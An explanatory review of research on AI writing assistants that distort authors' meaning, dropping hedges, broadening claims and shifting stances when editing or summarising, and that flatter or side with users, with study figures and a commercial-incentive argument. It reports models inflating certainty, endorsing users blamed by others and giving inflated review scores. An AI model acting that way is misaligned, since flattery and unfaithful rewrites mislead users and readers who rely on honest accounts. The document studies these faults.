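# Commercial incentives and whether AI assistants stay faithful to what users mean

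## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be faithful rather than flattering?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers written requests using a large language model, a statistical model that generates text a word or so at a time. People use assistants to look things up and get advice, and many also ask them to improve, shorten or comment on a piece of writing. Researchers have documented two faults in the responses. The assistant may change what the writing claims, often by making it sound more certain than the author was, and it may agree with the user or praise the work more than is warranted. A common commercial explanation for both faults is that customers like fluent, confident and agreeable text and few of them notice when a "may" has been dropped, so a developer earns little by making sure it stays in.

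Suppose a researcher writes the following sentence and asks an assistant to improve the style.

> Our results suggest that the drug may shorten hospital stays for some older patients.

Here are three possible replies:

- A: "Our results suggest that some older patients may leave hospital sooner if they take the drug."
- B: "The drug gets older patients home from hospital sooner."
- C: "This is a superb sentence, and your finding will transform hospital care. I would only trim it: 'Our results suggest the drug may shorten hospital stays for some older patients.'"

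Reply B is the best written of the three, but the researcher could not defend what it says. The original used three hedges, or words that limit a claim ("suggest", "may" and "some"), which Reply A keeps and Reply B drops. Faithfulness here means preserving what an author commits to when editing, summarising or rewriting the text, including how sure the author is and how far the claim extends. Reply B is unfaithful because it states a possibility as a fact and extends a claim about some patients to older patients generally.

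Reply C is faithful because the sentence it returns makes exactly the researcher's claim. However, the assistant had no grounds for its remark about hospital care. The remark is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or the work deserve. Flattery is sycophancy in the form of praise.

### Sounding sure and being right

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from factuality (whether the claim is true) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). If the drug helped every older patient, reply B would be true but still unfaithful, because the researcher never said so.

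Their definition is simple. Let c be a number between 0 and 1 for how sure a text sounds. The certainty difference of a rewrite is then

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source),

which is positive when the rewrite sounds surer than the source, negative when it sounds less sure, and zero when the certainty survives. A certainty distortion is any such change in a rewrite that should have preserved meaning. Removing confidence counts as much as adding it, so an assistant that sprinkles "perhaps" over a firm conclusion is also unfaithful.

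Belem and colleagues give a real example from a collection of radiology reports. One report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. A small open model, Qwen3 (8B), paraphrased the sentence and presented the disease as the definite cause.

A rewrite can preserve an author's uncertainty and still change the meaning, by dropping a "some" that limits a claim or by damaging the reasoning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar edit by a version of Claude Haiku that changed a student's argument about self-driving cars. The student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The model deleted "perhaps" and swapped the two sides of the comparison, so the premise became that the drawbacks did not outweigh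 the benefits. The model kept the student's conclusion, but the new premise supported the opposite one.

### Four tasks

Editing, summarising, answering and judging put different people's meaning at risk.

When an assistant edits a user's own draft, the user knows what they meant to claim and could, with patience, compare the two versions. If they miss a change in meaning, they are on record with a claim they may not be able to defend, and readers believe it more strongly than the user had reason to.

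Mistakes are harder to catch when an assistant summarises someone else's text. The author is absent, and the user often wants a summary because they have not read the source, so there may be nobody in the conversation who could notice a missing hedge. The omission misrepresents the author and misinforms the user, and sometimes the worst harm falls on a third person. In the radiology case, a clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a patient for the wrong disease.

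A question usually comes with no source text, so there is no author to be faithful to. The answer should be true and stated with the right degree of confidence. Sycophancy here means favoring the view the user has expressed, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. This harms the user and anyone who acts on what the user says.

Flattery arises most naturally when an assistant judges a user's work. Even if the assistant leaves the draft untouched, an inflated verdict harms the user, who sends out something weak, and whoever has to read it. A warm tone is poor evidence of flattery, though. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who says they like a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor. One reply grants that the poem has its appeal and then says it has important flaws. Another grants the appeal and calls the poem excellent.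 Both are courteous, but only in the second has the user's opinion changed the verdict. The paper calls this substantive sycophancy and distinguishes it from social sycophancy, which covers validation, praise and indirectness.

Tests can mistake considerate wording for sycophancy. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments that told people they were in the wrong, making the comments more considerate while keeping the verdict. The verdict survived in 97.9% of cases, yet standard tests scored the rewrites as markedly more sycophantic. Hedging is one way to make disagreement sound considerate, so a test of social sycophancy can penalise the caution that a faithful editor should preserve.

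The word "sycophancy" adds to the confusion. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace it to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and to Athenian rules on fig exports. Under those rules, a sycophant came to mean someone who made false accusations for gain. That sense implies a motive, which we need not attribute to a language model. Batzner and colleagues also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. They suggested "agreeableness bias" as a more careful name when researchers have not asked people how they perceive the replies. Later experiments have shown users such replies.

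### Why the two faults come apart

A user might write "Antibiotics probably cures most colds" and ask for a grammar check. An assistant that only changes "cures" to "cure" is faithful to the user's meaning but leaves a mistaken claim in place. If it silently substitutes "Antibiotics do not cure colds", it attributes to the user a true claim that they do not believe. It is better to fix the verb and mention the factual error separately, so the user can decide whether to change the claim.

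The reverse combination is just as easy to produce. An assistant can call the researcher's draft beautifully careful and then return reply B, which removes the caution it praised.

Evidence about flattery therefore does not automatically apply to unfaithfulness, or the reverse. An experiment showing that people like an assistant that agrees with them does not show whether they like, or even notice, an assistant removing a hedge from what they wrote. A link is plausible, since people may enjoy reading a bolder version of their own sentence, but someone has to test it.

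### How much of this work assistants do

Writing help is among the largest uses of ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, used automated classifiers to categorize messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, but total traffic grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing requests still more than tripled. Writing was the largest category of work messages, at about 40%.

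About two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user had supplied. Multiplying that by writing's share of all messages gives roughly 16% of the total, or close to three billion messages a week at the July 2025 volume of 18 billion. Editing accounts for at most that many, because Chatterji and colleagues also counted translation and requests to generate a summary or an argument. Their classifier also put editing and critiquing into a single category, so the figures don't separate requests for a faithful edit from requests for a critique.

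OpenAI's newer releases agree but give less detail. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than one billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking. It also reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, including editing. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use on consumer plans, though its share was falling as more specialised tasks grew. September 2026 figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) again show that writing is more common at work than outside it. All of these figures exclude business accounts, where much professional editing presumably happens.

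### How approval enters training

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give good answers. They may show it ideal replies, score its replies against known correct answers, or score them with a second model trained to grade quality.

Preference training, part of the second stage, adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that people, or models imitating people, rate higher. Usually the developer first trains a reward model on ratings to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses its scores to train the assistant.

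Unlike an arithmetic problem, a rewritten paragraph has no right answer to score it against. To find out whether it is faithful, a person or a model has to do a meaning check, which tests whether the rewrite commits its author to the same claims as the source. A rater who only picks the version that reads better has not tested this.

### The commercial argument

The argument that business incentives work against faithfulness has four premises. Each has supporters and critics, whose evidence often concerns only one of the two faults.

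1. Assistants distort meaning when they edit or summarise. Belem and colleagues and Abdulhai and colleagues both conclude this from comparing rewrites with their sources. Some users would dispute it about their own text: when writers studied by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, preferred an AI version of their political opinion to their own paragraph, they said in 52% of cases that it reflected their opinion better.

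2. Users prefer the distorted or agreeable output. On altered meaning, Röttger and colleagues found that writers chose the AI paragraph 63% of the time, although AI help made writers seem more confident and more extreme to readers. On agreement, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users rated an assistant with instructions to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, dispute the premise for sycophancy, because their participants found a more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

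3. Training passes that preference on to the model. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this for edited text, writing that language models have "no inherent incentive or mechanism" for maintaining the user's intended meaning. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, offer a rival account of sycophancy in which agreement earns no reward at all.

4. The market does not correct it. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, argues that competition pushes developers toward affirming their users. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 further models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy.

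If all four premises hold, there is an incentive gap, meaning that faithfulness is worth more to users and readers than a developer earns by supplying it. The argument depends heavily on the last premise, because otherwise a rival could win the customers by selling faithful editing. That premise is most plausible if faithfulness is a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after using it. Summaries fit that description better than edits do, because a user who wrote the draft can at least reread it.

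Concern for its reputation can give a company a reason to flatter users even without preference training. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, and users do not know how reliable it is on their subject. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to shade some answers toward what users already believe. This result applies to answers to questions and does not directly bear on lost hedges.

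Rozado's evidence on the market seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's. In an informal test of 2,400 simulated conversations, Rozado found that when users pushed back, newer models flattered them more often than some older models did. Conlon and Schwardmann tested first replies to people leaning toward a decision, so both results could be right. Neither test covered rewriting.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study, reports that many users believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged and attract subscribers, while others blamed the training process or users themselves. These beliefs are better evidence of users' distrust than of the company's intentions.

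Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, put the commercial view bluntly. In June 2025 he told Axios, in *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), that chatbots could show how confident the model is in an answer but that there is no real incentive for it: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Sanders supports the technology and said in the same article that people should be using it twice as much. His remark is an industry observer's opinion, offered without data, and it concerns invented facts in answers. To show confidence in an answer, the developer has to estimate how likely the model is to be right. When an assistant edits a text, the author has already supplied the confidence level and the assistant only has to preserve it, so the cost Sanders had in mind may be much smaller.

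## How often do AI assistants change what an author meant?

How often AI assistants change an author's meaning depends on the task and on what counts as a change. When researchers asked models to reword single sentences, the models changed how sure the sentence sounded in between an eighth and three-quarters of cases. Other studies found broader claims and shifted opinions. Almost all of this evidence concerns faithfulness, and only one result, on the scores in AI-written peer reviews, comes close to measuring flattery.

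### Comparing two versions of a sentence

The most detailed figures on lost hedges come from Belem and colleagues. They took 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, choosing the radiology sentences so that at least half contained a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". They asked models to paraphrase every sentence, and also to rewrite the scientific findings in the style of The New York Times and the radiology findings in plain language for a patient. They kept the instructions simple to match those of ordinary users.

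To calculate the certainty difference δ, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which. They compared texts in pairs because older classifiers, which scored each text on its own, gave nearly everything a high score and could not separate moderately certain sentences from very certain ones. The model rated which text sounded more certain on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It rated each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the two ratings favored different texts. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, so a slight change counts as much as a drastic one.

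To check the method, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator. The model therefore predicts how readers in general will take a sentence better than a typical reader does, though that is a fairly low bar when readers disagree this much. The large gaps between tasks are more reliable than any exact percentage.

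### How often certainty changes

Belem and colleagues first tested one model from each of five families: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 (70B) and Qwen3 (8B). Even when the task was only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the distortion rate ranged from 37.5% for GPT-5.4 nano to 64% for Llama. Rewriting for a newspaper raised the rate further, to about 75% for both Claude Haiku and Gemini. These two models used the language of science journalism, such as "Scientists have" and "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". Cutting hedges also shortens a sentence, but differences in length did not fully explain the effect.

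Rates were lower for radiology, at 24% to 38% for paraphrases. For four of the five models, simplifying the findings for a patient changed certainty less often than paraphrasing them did.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on scientific findings, and on radiology Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

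A tilt toward certainty could be an artefact, since a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of tentative and confident source sentences. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between 50% and 75% of the tentative sentences, whereas the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the confident sentences.

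Some larger models did better than smaller ones. The table shows the results for newspaper rewrites as percentages of sentences. The last column is the total minus the percentage that sounded more certain after rewriting.

| Model | Certainty changed | Surer | Less sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
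| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

Within the Claude family, the larger models strengthened fewer claims, though even Opus changed the certainty of more than half the sentences. The GPT models were the exception. The largest, GPT-5.4, changed about as many sentences as the smallest, but it weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening a claim also distorts it, so GPT-5.4 is no more faithful than the smaller GPT models. Its results do show that a capable commercial model need not strengthen claims more often than it weakens them. On radiology paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

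Journalists drop hedges too. Belem and colleagues ran the same comparison on news stories people had written about these findings, and 23.9% differed in certainty from the source, against 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is uncontrolled because the journalists had other information and aims, and their task was not to reword a single sentence. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that the models were only copying the average habits of the press.

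#### Longer texts and repeated rewriting

Models changed the certainty of claims less often when they worked from whole documents. With 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims. These changes were more lopsided, though, with models making claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as less certain. With full radiology findings, the rate was 2% to 5%. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as initial evidence because they had not checked the document-level method against human readers.

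Text also passes through an assistant more than once, as when someone paraphrases a summary of a summary. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model reword its own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the damage came with the first rewrite. For radiology, it accumulated. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share of sentences that had become less certain barely changed for any model. One possible reason for the accumulation is that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, so more remained to be lost after the first round.

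In a second radiology study, *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had models rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports as summaries, standardised reports or teaching cases. Ansari calls the loss of uncertain language in the rewritten versions "hedging collapse".

### Claims that grow broader

Summaries can also stretch how far a claim extends, even when they keep its uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for conclusions of three types:

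- statements about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- results in the present tense, where the authors had used the past tense about their own sample;
- recommendations to act, where the authors had only described what they found.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a conclusion like this, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 89 of Llama 3.3's. The Claude models did much better, and none of their sets of summaries differed significantly from the originals on this measure. Among the models available in early 2025, newer ones tended to do worse than older ones.

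Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones from NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for doctors. This is a fairer comparison than the one with newspapers, because the experts and models had summarised the same 100 medical articles for much the same purpose. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves, which suggests that summarising does not have to broaden conclusions this much.

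Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard, though. They counted changing "patients improved" to "patients improve" as a broader claim, which many scientists would let pass. They compared claims with the original text and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. That is the right choice for measuring faithfulness, but it means that some of the changes they counted were harmless.

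### Opinions that move

Essays and social media posts raise a different worry, which is that the assistant changes what side the author appears to be on.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini and 45 to write alone. A second model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the assistant than among those who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30 in every 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would have been.

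The comparison can't establish that heavy use "results in" more neutral essays, as Abdulhai and colleagues write. The study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. About half of those with access used it lightly, and 12 of the 55 declined to have it write any of their essay; the heavy users were the rest. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the AI write the essay, and a neutral essay would represent them well. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would have preserved the randomisation. The heavy users also wrote no draft of their own, so there was no earlier statement of their view to compare with the essay.

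Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but they were just as satisfied with them. So satisfaction is a poor sign that an assistant has kept the author's voice. The survey doesn't show whether it is also a poor sign that the assistant has kept the author's claims.

#### Revising a finished draft

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. This let them compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

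The researchers measured the changes with embeddings, which turn each text into a point in a space where texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, in much the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but were still substantial when the models were told to make minimal edits or fix only the grammar.

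An embedding reflects wording and tone as well as content, so a large shift does not prove that a claim has changed. Some of the shift certainly came from style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and added many adjectives. Abdulhai and colleagues support the claim that meaning changed with examples, such as the grammar edit that reversed a student's premise, but do not report how many essays changed position. In another example, a student listed the arguments on each side, granted that both made valid points and then came down in favour of self-driving cars. In its general revision, GPT-5 mini dropped the concession and most of the opposing case, and wrote that "a careful assessment shows" the benefits outweigh the risks. The revision kept the student's conclusion but presented it as much better supported than the student had claimed.

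The peer reviews are a different kind of evidence because the assistant was judging someone's work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 18,000 reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. Scores averaged 4.43 in the reviews attributed to models and 4.13 in those by people. The researchers call this a full point in their abstract, but the averages differ by 0.3. Inflated scores are typical of flattery, although here they benefited strangers whose papers were under review rather than the reviewers using the assistant.

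#### A push in one direction

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether edits favour one side of a debate. They had nine models from five families write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, using texts by real people, and told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). An edit's bias is the new post's score minus the original's.

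Gemma 3 (12B), an open model from Google, moved posts on average towards "in favour" on every topic in the main test except atheism, where it moved them the other way. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, with no significant bias in a few cases. Simply making every opinion firmer would not produce these shifts, because supporters would move up and opponents down, leaving the average near zero. The main analysis leaves out posts whose stance flipped altogether, on the grounds that users would probably not publish them, but including them gave similar results.

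The scores measure how confidently the classifiers place a text with the supporters or the opponents, so a post may score higher because it is clearer rather than because its opinion is stronger.

Small shifts could still matter if enough people use the same assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues worked this out with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their own starting opinion with the opinions they see around them. Let λ be the weight people give to their starting opinion. Suppose that everyone's posts pass through an AI system which turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion that the system leaves unchanged and m lies between 0 and 1. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, then

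long-run shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × average bias of a single edit.

With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or nearly 3. The bias grows because people absorb their neighbours' edited opinions and then post their own, which the system edits again. In simulations on a real Twitter network with 60% of users adopting the tool, the shift reached 8.9 times the initial bias. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has observed the effect on an actual platform.

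### Neutral essays with surer sentences

The neutral essays seem to conflict with the rest of this evidence, particularly the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. On a 100-point scale, readers in that experiment rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when the writers had used AI.

Stance and certainty are different properties. "Research clearly shows that money makes some people happier and others more anxious" is a confident sentence, but an essay full of such sentences would count as neutral. An assistant can make each claim in a text sound more certain while arranging the claims so that the text as a whole takes no side.

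The tasks also differed. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's opinion, as a rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph. Heavy users in the essay study could ask for an essay by giving only the question, and a model given no opinion may well produce a balanced discussion. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, heavy users who first told the assistant what they thought should have got less neutral essays than those who didn't, which could be checked using the recorded conversations.

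Röttger and colleagues, like Belem and colleagues, found that AI assistants were most likely to remove doubt from the writing of people who had the most doubt to convey. AI help raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident, but by only 2.6 points for writers who already sounded confident.

### Possible causes

Belem and colleagues consider three explanations for the changes in certainty.

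One possible explanation is that a model strengthens claims it "believes" and weakens those it doubts. But a comparison of each model's own position on the scientific claims with the direction of its changes showed no meaningful relationship (a correlation of about −0.1). For political topics, Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion a model expressed when asked directly and the bias of its edits. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns certainty about individual findings and the second concerns average stance on a topic. Atheism was an exception among the topics in the second study, as the models spoke favourably of it but edited posts against it.

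Another possibility is that models learn the conventions of each kind of writing from their training text. Science journalists favour bold statements and radiologists have standard ways of expressing doubt, which would fit the higher rates for news and the lower rates for medicine.

The last possible cause is post-training, which may favour answers that seem fluent and decisive. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for confident wording appeared after preference training. They point out that this work did not examine rewriting, so it does not show that post-training caused what they measured.

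If convention is the main cause, models would drop hedges even if nobody had ever rated their answers. The commercial argument would then have to be that developers have little reason to fix the problem, not that they created it. The results for GPT-5.4 are also hard to reconcile with the claim that approval always pushes a model towards confidence.

### Asking the model to preserve meaning

Asking an assistant to preserve the author's meaning reduces distortion but doesn't eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and do not change how certain the text is. Averaged over the five models, all three together cut the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the imbalance between claims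 made stronger and claims made weaker. That balance does little for an individual author, whose paragraph may still be distorted in either direction.

Vaguer requests can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely overall. With that instruction, the number of additional broad conclusions per hundred summaries of medical abstracts, compared with the originals, rose from 26 to 67 for DeepSeek and from 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Röttger and colleagues found that a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce how extreme the writers seemed.

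Tsirtsis and colleagues always asked the models to preserve meaning, so the biases they report remained despite that request. An earlier workshop version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* nevertheless calls the biases "easily controllable" by changing a model's instructions. Both can be true, because it is easier to push a model's edits in a chosen direction than to keep them from leaning in any direction. For example, when the researchers put a conservative viewpoint in the instructions, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and sometimes reversed.

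A company can also steer an assistant through its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok explains other people's posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported the author's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They traced the difference to one line of X's published instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Explaining a post is a different task from editing one, but the case shows that an operator's wording can produce a slant that training did not.

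Users who access a model through its programming interface can also change its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Evidence conflicts on whether lowering it makes the output more faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee found the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, whereas Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion rose when they removed the randomness. The two studies measured different faults in different models, and there is no good reason yet to recommend either setting for faithful editing.

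Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that differ, which would need a reliable automated meaning check.

### What the measures leave out

Comparing how certain two versions sound will not catch a reversed argument if both sound equally sure, and a test for broad conclusions will not catch a missing "perhaps". Counting hedges does not solve this, because words that signal doubt vary by field, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that existing methods do not separate real expressions of uncertainty from performed hesitancy. A model could delete the one "may" that mattered, add a few cautious phrases elsewhere, and appear more careful than the author.

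The studies are also little help in judging whether authors would mind these changes. People hedge out of politeness or habit as well as doubt, and a good human editor cuts some of those hedges. If a student writes "I sort of feel that the results might possibly indicate", nearly any improvement will raise the expressed certainty, and the student may be grateful. Belem and colleagues would count that edit as a distortion. An unknown share of the changes they counted must be edits like this, though the share is probably smaller in radiology, where the wording of doubt follows professional conventions.

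Röttger and colleagues asked writers which kinds of change they would accept, on a scale from 0 to 100. Writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8 and seeming more informative at 72.5, but seeming more politically extreme at only 35. They could correct the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it just 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor.

That could mean they had read the text closely and were content, or that they had not seen what had changed. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that people writing with AI suggestions did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the final text. Baumler, Bao and colleagues found something similar with style in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, in which 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The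 edited versions were still closer to the AI's style than to the participants' unaided writing, but the participants considered them just as representative of how they write.

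## Do users prefer confident and agreeable answers?

People usually prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that says they are wrong, although participants in one large experiment slightly disliked an assistant that was more agreeable than today's assistants. There is less evidence on whether users prefer confident answers. Hedges make people trust an assistant's answers less, but no published experiment appears to have asked writers to choose between an edit that keeps their hedge and a smoother one that drops it.

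### How often assistants take the user's side

To measure how much AI models agree with users, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three sets of prompts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The first set held 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had answered. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The third held 6,560 statements in which people mention doing something harmful, deceptive or irresponsible.

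The measure was the share of clear verdicts that went the user's way:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies).

On the advice questions, the human endorsement rate was 39%, while the models averaged about 87%, 48 points higher. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed. When they took a stand on one of the harmful actions, they endorsed it 47% of the time.

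The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and press accounts differ on what that means. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm a user's view. The Decoder gave the gaps on the advice questions in percentage points, from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most. Percentage points must be right, because the 49 covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together, according to Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, and a percentage increase over zero can't be calculated. A model that endorsed the user's action 87% of the time, 48 percentage points more often than a person, would do so only 58% of the time if it were 48% more likely to than a person.

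The 87% excludes replies that took no explicit stand, which left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the typical model. So the models mostly avoided a verdict, and when they gave one it usually favoured the user. The Reddit test contains only posters whom the forum had blamed, so it can show that a model is too lenient but not that it is too harsh. The models are also old by now. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models, which they tested between March and August 2025.

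### How people rate an assistant that agrees

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them, as the forum had. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

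After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeing version rated its replies 9% higher in quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Each difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and results were similar for the imagined quarrels. Those who had talked to the agreeing version were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

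However, this comparison was between extremes. According to the preprint, one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People evidently prefer approval to condemnation when the chatbot's verdict is fixed in advance, but that does not mean they would reject a fair assessment. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

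In one of the experiments, half the replies had a friendly, human style and half a machine-like one. The style made little difference to the ratings, so warmth was not the main appeal of the agreeing chatbot. Participants often called that chatbot objective, fair or honest, and they said the same of the disapproving one about as often.

Rathje and colleagues found that in political conversations, too, people rated sycophantic chatbots' replies higher and were more willing to use those chatbots again, while their attitudes became more extreme (summarised in Batista and Griffiths, 2026, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with versions of GPT-4o, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

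#### Agreement against neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included the neutral version that had been missing. To make it, they had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then used a second pass to remove language that validated the user. They also made a sycophantic version that supported the user's views and a challenging one that questioned them. In one study, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each version, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have received in an even split.

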